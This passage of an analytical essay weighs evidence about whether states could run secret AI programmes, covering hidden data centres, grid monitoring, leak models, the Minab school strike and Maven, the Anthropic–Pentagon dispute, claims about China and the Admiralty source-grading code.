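| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Far more cooling equipment than a building of its size normally has | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | Low |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Could fit in a 12-metre container | Very low |

The dividing line of about 10 megawatts comes from a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the test didn't include sites that anyone had tried to disguise. They think nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

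Public lists of data centres are incomplete. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, permits, news reports and satellite images, and focuses on those planned to reach at least 100 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites it has identified hold only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Most of the rest are presumably in ordinary commercial buildings, so a site's absence from the list is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

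Money is another constraint. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of the country's GDP. No reliable public total exists for military AI spending, but the four contracts of July 2025 were worth at most $800 million together, or about 0.1% of that $670 billion. The entire American intelligence budget was about $106 billion in the 2024 financial year. Even if intelligence agencies had spent all of it on AI, that would have been less than a third of the $413 billion that Quartz (2026) reports for capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2025.

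A government wouldn't have to match the whole industry, though, because companies build much of their capacity to serve customers, and training a single model takes far less. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 H100s running without interruption could perform 10²⁷ operations in two years, drawing 32 megawatts with cooling. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On Parshall's generous assumptions, the same chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks.

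This is the best argument that a state could hide a leading model, and it considerably weakens the argument based on enormous data centres. But a secret programme would also have to know how to train such a model. Companies learn this from large numbers of experiments, many of which fail, and they probably use much more computing power on them than on the final training run. To stay ahead, a secret programme would have to run its own experiments and train a new model every few months as the companies improved theirs.

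### Where a programme could hide

A state could hide its chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall assumes that the hidden site would stand out unless the factory used at least five times as much power as the site. For 20,000 H100s, that means an industrial plant averaging at least 150 megawatts. The United States has only about fifty such plants, including refineries, steel mills and chemical works. Inspectors could visit all of them if the government let them in.

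A state could also split the training among many small sites that exchange their results from time to time. Parshall considers sites with 16 H100s each, so 20,000 chips would need 1,250 sites, plus more for the extra computing this method requires. Each site would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households, whereas most businesses use less at night. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a load nearly as steady as an AI site's.

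Power companies have found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were operating at the peak, each using 20–40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

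This method suits a government looking for private evaders. It is much less useful for detecting a state's own programme, because that state can tell its power companies to keep quiet and is unlikely to give foreign inspectors its meter readings. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own electricity.

The sea is a poor place to hide a large AI data centre, mainly because large training runs need frequent repairs. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, there were 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians can't walk over to a failed cable on the seabed as they can on land. Teague and colleagues think satellites would probably miss a working underwater site, but might well spot the ships that laid its power cables or came to service it. They consider an underground site, or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building,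 much more likely than an underwater one.

The easiest way to hide an AI project may be to run it in a known data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that even when Epoch AI finds a site, its users may not be known. A government could therefore rent or requisition part of a commercial data centre without satellite images revealing the change. Baker and colleagues (2025) propose inspections and security cameras for such cases in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but these depend on an agreement that doesn't exist yet.

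Hiding this way would mean sharing the secret with a company, and would probably also limit the government's lead. The company would know roughly how much computing the government was using and could use the same kind of chips for its own models.

### Ideas, stolen models and early access

Better training methods would be easier to hide than chips. Parshall uses an estimate that improved methods currently cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods would make 20,000 chips as useful as 180,000. A state with that lead could match a company with far more chips, from a site that satellites might miss.

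The history of cryptography shows that a secret lead of two years or more is possible, but it would be harder to keep in AI. So many people are now looking for the same improvements that someone else would probably find them sooner. Researchers also change jobs and take ideas with them. And a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so a state would need a lot of computing power to test a discovery.

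Stealing a model is quicker than inventing one. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, gets the model without paying for the research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed to protect models from theft by states. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American and Chinese companies sometimes rent space in the same data centre, where a spy could plant a device without hacking anything.

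A state that stole a company's model would match the company only until the company trained a better one. The state could train the stolen model further, but the company could do the same with the original. A government with early access to a company's unreleased models may be months ahead of the public without being ahead of the company. Theft or early access could explain why a state had surprisingly capable AI, but neither would put it far ahead of the leading companies.

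### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has a large secret programme, and investigators then look for one and find no trace. How much the listener should lower that estimate depends on how likely the investigators were to miss a real programme. The 10% is illustrative, because nobody knows the real figure.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a large secret programme exists, and that investigators would miss it 20% of the time. If there is no programme, they will find nothing 95% of the time, and the other 5% of the time they will find something suspicious but innocent, such as an unexplained building with a lot of cooling equipment. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 have a programme, and investigators miss 20 of them. The other 900 have no programme, and investigators find nothing in 855. So a programme exists in 20 of the 875 cases where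 they find nothing, and finding nothing should lower the estimated chance of a programme from 10% to about 2%.

If investigators would miss a small programme 90% of the time, they find nothing in 90 of the 100 cases where it exists. Finding nothing then lowers the listener's belief that it exists only to 90 out of 945, or about 9.5%, so the listener learns almost nothing from the search.

Most people who suspect a secret programme haven't decided how big it is. If they divide their 10% equally between a large programme and a small one, the same failed search lowers the large one to about 1% and leaves the small one at 5%. Their total belief falls to about 6%, and they should now think that any secret programme is probably small.

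Finding something suspicious would change the estimates much more than finding nothing. On the same figures, it would raise the estimated probability of a large programme from 10% to 64%, because investigators would find signs of a real one 80% of the time and raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when none existed. For a small programme, the probability would rise only to 18%, since most such discoveries would be false alarms.

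People who believe in a secret programme can always explain a failed search by saying the state is very good at hiding, but that isn't evidence that the programme exists. If investigators would find nothing whether or not it existed, someone who gave it a 10% chance before the search should still give it 10%. They still need a reason for having started at 10% instead of 1%.

### How long insiders keep quiet

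Insiders can expose a programme that satellites miss. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives a simple model of how long a secret lasts. Each insider has a small chance, p, of exposing the secret in any year, deliberately or by accident. With N insiders, the chance that at least one exposes it in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. The chance that the secret is out after t years is L = 1 − e^(−tφ).

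Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee experiment (in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated) and bad forensic science at the FBI. PRISM gave the lowest estimate, and so the one most favourable to keeping secrets, at about 4 leaks per million insiders a year.

With 5,000 insiders, the model gives a 2% chance of a leak each year and 18% over ten years. With 100,000, the chance is 28% in the first year and 96% over ten. Secrets known to few people can last for decades. If 300 people had known about GCHQ's discovery for 24 years, the model would have given only a 3% chance of a leak.

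These results depend heavily on p. The FBI case gave an estimate 60 times higher than PRISM did, and using it raises the ten-year figure for 5,000 insiders from 18% to more than 99.9%. Grimes accepts that p may be too high because his sample includes only exposed secrets. But counting too many insiders makes p too low, and for PRISM he counted all 30,000 NSA employees, most of whom probably knew nothing about it.

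The original paper also contained a mathematical mistake. When the number of insiders changes, the yearly risk (φ) changes too, and the model has to add up the risk from each year. Grimes had instead multiplied the latest year's risk by the number of years (t). In one example, where the insiders gradually died, the calculated chance that the secret was already out rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because a secret that is out stays out. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this by replacing tφ with the integral of φ over time. The results for a constant number of insiders didn't change.

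The model also oddly never gives more than a 63% chance of a leak in the first year, even if millions of people know, because φ is a probability and can't exceed 1. This cap on φ barely affects the result for a programme with 5,000 insiders. But Grimes calculated that a faked moon landing known to 411,000 NASA employees would take 3.7 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Without the cap, it would take only 1.8 years.

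The ten-year figures may be too reassuring for AI. A secret state programme started in late 2023, after ChatGPT had shown what large models could do, could have leaked for only three years so far. Under the model, a programme with 5,000 insiders would have about a 6% chance of exposure in that time. The lack of a leak is therefore weak evidence against a programme of that size, and weaker still if most of the staff don't know what they are working on, as was the case in the Manhattan Project.

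The model also relies on the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret, which is often untrue. Other people had questioned the ethics of the Tuskegee experiment before Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters about bad science at the FBI to his superiors, who ignored them for years. An insider who revealed a secret AI programme without documents might have even less success, because the public would struggle to tell the warning from all the false rumours about secret AI.

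## What is an executive's word worth on secret military or state AI?

AI executives can reliably describe what their companies have sold to a government, but they know little about what the government does with it. They know even less about other countries' secret programmes, and they often bring those programmes up when they want something. What they say about either should seldom change a listener's view much.

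A listener can ask whether someone who talks about secret AI could know about it, whether they are allowed to discuss it, and what they gain by doing so. People with access to a secret programme usually aren't allowed to discuss it, so the people who discuss it most freely are often those who know least.

### Clearances and compartments

The United States sorts secret information into three levels (confidential, secret and top secret) according to how much its release would harm national security. A security clearance means that the government trusts someone with information up to a given level, but they can see a particular secret only if they need it for their work. The government keeps the most sensitive programmes in compartments, each with its own access list. Someone may maintain a programme's computers without learning what they are for, and a general with a top-secret clearance may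 never hear that the programme exists.

An executive's clearance is therefore weak evidence that they know about any particular programme. An engineer from one compartment who describes the whole programme is guessing about the other compartments, though the guess may be good.

People with security clearances also sign agreements to keep what they learn secret, and they can go to prison for revealing it. If they leak something under their own name, the risk they take is evidence that they are sincere. But an executive who only hints at having seen things they can't discuss can sound authoritative without taking that risk, and nobody can check whether they know anything secret.

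### Official silence and denial

In 1975 a journalist, Harriet Phillippi, asked the CIA for records of its efforts to stop newspapers reporting on the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had such records. Officials still give this answer, even when they have nothing to hide, because if they denied false stories and kept quiet about true ones, anyone could uncover a secret by asking about it.

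Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* reads too much into such a silence. American forces had used an AI-assisted targeting platform called Maven in their war on Iran, and the writer noted that nobody would say whether Maven was involved in a strike on a school, "which pretty much tells you right there that it was". The writer argued that they would otherwise deny it. But suppose officials would refuse to comment 95% of the time if Maven was involved and 90% if it wasn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that it was involved should move to only 51%. Later reports did link Maven to the strike, so the conclusion may well be right, but the silence was very weak evidence for it.

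Denials can be just as uninformative. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later Edward Snowden's leaks showed that it was collecting their phone records. Officials may deny a secret programme to protect it or because they haven't been told about it, so a denial may come whether or not the programme exists.

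### The school in Minab

The strike Truthdig's writer had in mind took place in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. A United Nations mission found that two American cruise missiles had hit a primary school and killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The software company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which at the time ran Anthropic's Claude alongside other AI tools.

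In June, Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei what part Claude had played in the Iran school strike. He replied, "We don't know exactly how these models were used" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). He also said that Anthropic had established the principle that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought the military had followed it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that someone who doesn't know how the model was used can't know whether anyone obeyed the principle. The objection is right, although Amodei did say "I think". He could know what rule Anthropic had set, but not what officers did that morning. An Amnesty International USA press release quotes a firmer statement from him, "a human made that final call, not Claude", which goes further beyond what he could know.

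His admission of ignorance is easier to believe because it was awkward for Anthropic, which had just fought the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. It suggests that Anthropic might not find out if the military broke the rules. It also fits Bloomberg's earlier reporting that AI companies have little oversight of the tools they supply for combat. But ignorance can also help a supplier, since it is hard to blame a company for a decision it didn't know about.

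Senior rank doesn't make up for a lack of access. In October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes points out that this was only his assessment. Petraeus knows how American commanders usually choose targets, so his guess is better than most, but he wasn't describing anything he had seen.

Even if both men are right, the human decision may not have involved much judgement. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people would have been reviewing targets at once. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the project that produced Maven, warned that adding Claude to it could weaken human judgement. He had more reason than most to defend the system, so his doubts deserve some weight.

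### What the press found and the Pentagon released

The best evidence about Minab comes from people inside the government who spoke without permission. Within two weeks, the New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers had relied on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Time (2026). The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), spoke to more than a dozen people who would not be named, two of whom confirmed that the initial inquiry pointed to the American military.

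President Trump was meanwhile blaming Iran for the strike. Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2026), in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*, compared his claim with evidence that a Tomahawk missile had landed in the area around the school. Only the United States was using Tomahawks in this war, so readers could judge who was responsible better from the published videos and satellite images than from the president's word.

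In September Bloomberg published a longer investigation, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still listed the school as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that Maven had included it among its recommended targets. Some staff had trusted those recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes.

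*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) adds a detail from Bloomberg that shows how little an insider may know. An analyst had noticed by 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database, and the people choosing targets never saw it.

Erfan, whose newsletter campaigns against the Trump administration, also quotes Palantir's defence to Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is about Palantir's duties, not the cause of the strike. Maven could have worked as designed and still have helped to turn an old record into a target. Outsiders can't check the second claim because the most relevant evidence is in a report the Pentagon hasn't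 published.

After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed. Erfan treats this as fixing the fault that investigators had found. The new feature does suggest that Maven could have had such a check earlier, but a careful company would add one whether or not its software had contributed. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove fault, partly because that would discourage repairs.

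None of this shows what Claude did. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. That could be true even if other AI in Maven recommended the school, because Maven is a collection of tools. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists generative AI as one of six basic capabilities, alongside others such as managing targets and detecting objects in images.

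According to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, by June the Pentagon had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby base, and had not admitted harming civilians. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reported in July that there was still no final account. The Senate Armed Services Committee had voted to limit the defence secretary's travel budget until the findings came out.

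In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and the findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Headlines and summaries that began "A Pentagon investigation found", such as the summary of Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), therefore described what unnamed people said about the investigation.

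### When the company and the state disagree

Anthropic and the Pentagon agree that their dispute was over whether the military could use Claude for any lawful purpose. A listener can be fairly confident in an account that two opponents share, because either would gain by exposing the other's mistake.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what happened beforehand. Emil Michael of the Pentagon alleged that Palantir had told the department about Anthropic asking whether its models were used in the mission to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic replied that it had not discussed particular operations with Palantir or any other partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters" (Fortune, 2026).

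Michael was repeating what Palantir had reportedly said, and his account suits the Pentagon, which wanted to show that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier. Anthropic probably knows better than Michael what its staff asked, but its denial doesn't cover technical talks. Both accounts could be nearly true if an engineer asked a question that Anthropic considered routine and Palantir heard as an objection.

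Palantir is the obvious third witness, but it sells to the Pentagon and was using Anthropic's models, so it had reasons to please both. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that its products would probably work with other companies' models in future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). The original messages would be better evidence than another interview with any of the three.

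The courts have considered whether the government could lawfully punish Anthropic, which is a different question. By June a federal judge in California had blocked the Pentagon's attempt to cut ties, while an appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the blacklisting during the case. Prior (2026), in *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir*, reports that in August a judge permanently blocked the supply-chain risk label as illegal and baseless. Such a ruling makes the Pentagon's stated reasons for the label less credible, but it doesn't show who said what about Venezuela.

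Legal papers can still reveal facts that neither companies nor armies volunteer. A government legal brief disclosed that Elon Musk's Grok was used in Maven for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. Like sworn testimony, a brief is usually better evidence than a press statement on a plain matter of fact.

### Claims about China

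Executives who say that China is close behind, or about to win, use the claim to support very different policies. Amodei argues that America should sell China fewer advanced chips. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes those chips, has argued for selling China more. He told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, then softened this to "nanoseconds behind". In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and in the same submission asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted work.

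The three companies agree that China is close, but each had a reason to say so, which makes their agreement weaker corroboration. Their disagreement about what to do doesn't show that the claim is false. Listeners can test the claim by comparing Chinese models with American ones, since many of the best Chinese models are free to download. Executives have no advantage over the public when they talk about what China is doing in secret.

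Much of China's ambition in AI is public. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through industry and public services. Neither plan rules out a secret project to build AGI, but a race to build it could also be public. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, openly says that it is trying to build AGI.

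Procurement records, which list what an army wants to buy, give a more detailed picture. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified 343 AI-related contracts among Chinese military purchases from 2020 and estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases included autonomous vehicles and tools for analysing intelligence and predicting when equipment would fail. A later CSET study of contracts from 2023 and 2024 found many civilian companies and universities among the suppliers.

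These records are good evidence that China's armed forces want specialised AI and buy much of it from outside. They are weak evidence about whether a general AI far ahead of the companies' exists, because the most sensitive purchases presumably never appear in public and the 2020 contracts predate ChatGPT. But they are more useful than a chief executive's speech to American lawmakers, because an official writing a tender has little reason to impress those lawmakers.

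Some claims of Chinese secrecy do hold up. In December 2025 Reuters described a secret project in Shenzhen that had built a prototype of the machines used to make the most advanced chips. According to its sources, the prototype could generate the light these machines need but had not yet made working chips. Someone could fairly cite this report as evidence that China is racing in secret or that it was still years behind in chipmaking.

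### Andreessen and the White House

In December 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen described meetings he had that spring with officials in President Biden's White House. He said they told him that two or three large companies would control AI in close cooperation with the government, and that funding start-ups was pointless. By his account, when he objected that nobody could restrict the mathematics behind AI, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the Cold War and could do it again. Ben Buchanan, who had advised the White House on AI, later disputed his description of the administration's plans.

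Andreessen was in the room, so he could know what the officials said, but not, from a conversation, whether the government had adopted a plan. He also had reasons to dramatise the story, because his firm invests in AI start-ups and he had publicly backed Trump. Buchanan knew the policy because he had helped to make it, which also gave him an interest in defending it. He could be right about the policy even if a colleague had spoken loosely.

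The Cold War comparison is partly right. Under a 1946 law, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. But most of physics stayed public. The administration's published AI policy also doesn't look like a plan to shut out start-ups. Its 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report to the government and directed agencies to promote competition. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting models that anyone can download, for the time being.

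A reasonable listener might conclude that an official probably said something alarming about government control, but that the White House probably had no settled plan to allow only three companies. Both could be true without either man lying. Notes made at the meeting could still change this conclusion.

### Grading the source and the claim

Intelligence analysts deal with conflicts like this by judging the source and the information separately. The best-known method, the Admiralty code, gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. British naval intelligence developed it around the time of the Second World War, and NATO countries still use versions of it.

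| Letter | The source is | Number | The information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

F and 6 mean that the analyst doesn't know, so F isn't worse than E. A stranger may turn out to be an excellent source. The two grades can also differ widely, because habitual liars sometimes tell the truth and honest experts can make mistakes.

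Amodei's remark that a human made the final decision in Minab might earn a C2. He gets a C because he is a serious source on his own products but had no access to the strike. The claim gets a 2, for "probably true", because Bloomberg's sources independently described Maven as advising people who then decided, and Amodei's word adds little to their evidence.

The findings in Bloomberg's investigation need separate grades. The finding that the military used outdated records might be a B2, since earlier reports agreed and satellite images show that walls had separated the school from the base years before. It shouldn't get a 1, because the newspapers' sources may all have been repeating the same internal review. The finding that staff trusted Maven too much might be a B3, because it depends on what a few people said about their colleagues, and some of those people may have preferred to blame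 the software.

An anonymous letter that circulated online in November 2023 deserves an F5. Its writer claimed that an OpenAI system had found a way to break AES-192, a widely used form of encryption, and that the company had alerted the NSA. Nobody could identify the writer, and the claim contradicted decades of public research on the cipher. The writer's identity would have mattered little if the letter had included a decrypted message for cryptographers to check, but it didn't.

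Other people might reasonably choose different grades, as trained analysts do. When the psychologist Michael Samet asked US Army officers in 1975 how likely a report with a given grade was to be true, their answers varied widely. A 1968 Army study had found that analysts usually gave matching grades, such as B2 or C3, as if the letter and number recorded a single judgement. That defeats the purpose of the code, which is to stop a source's reputation from deciding whether people believe the claim.

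The code also has no way to record a motive that applies to one claim and not another. Huang may deserve a B on how chips work and a D on whether America should export them. If an analyst writes down the reason for each grade and the probability it stands for, the next reader can dispute either one.
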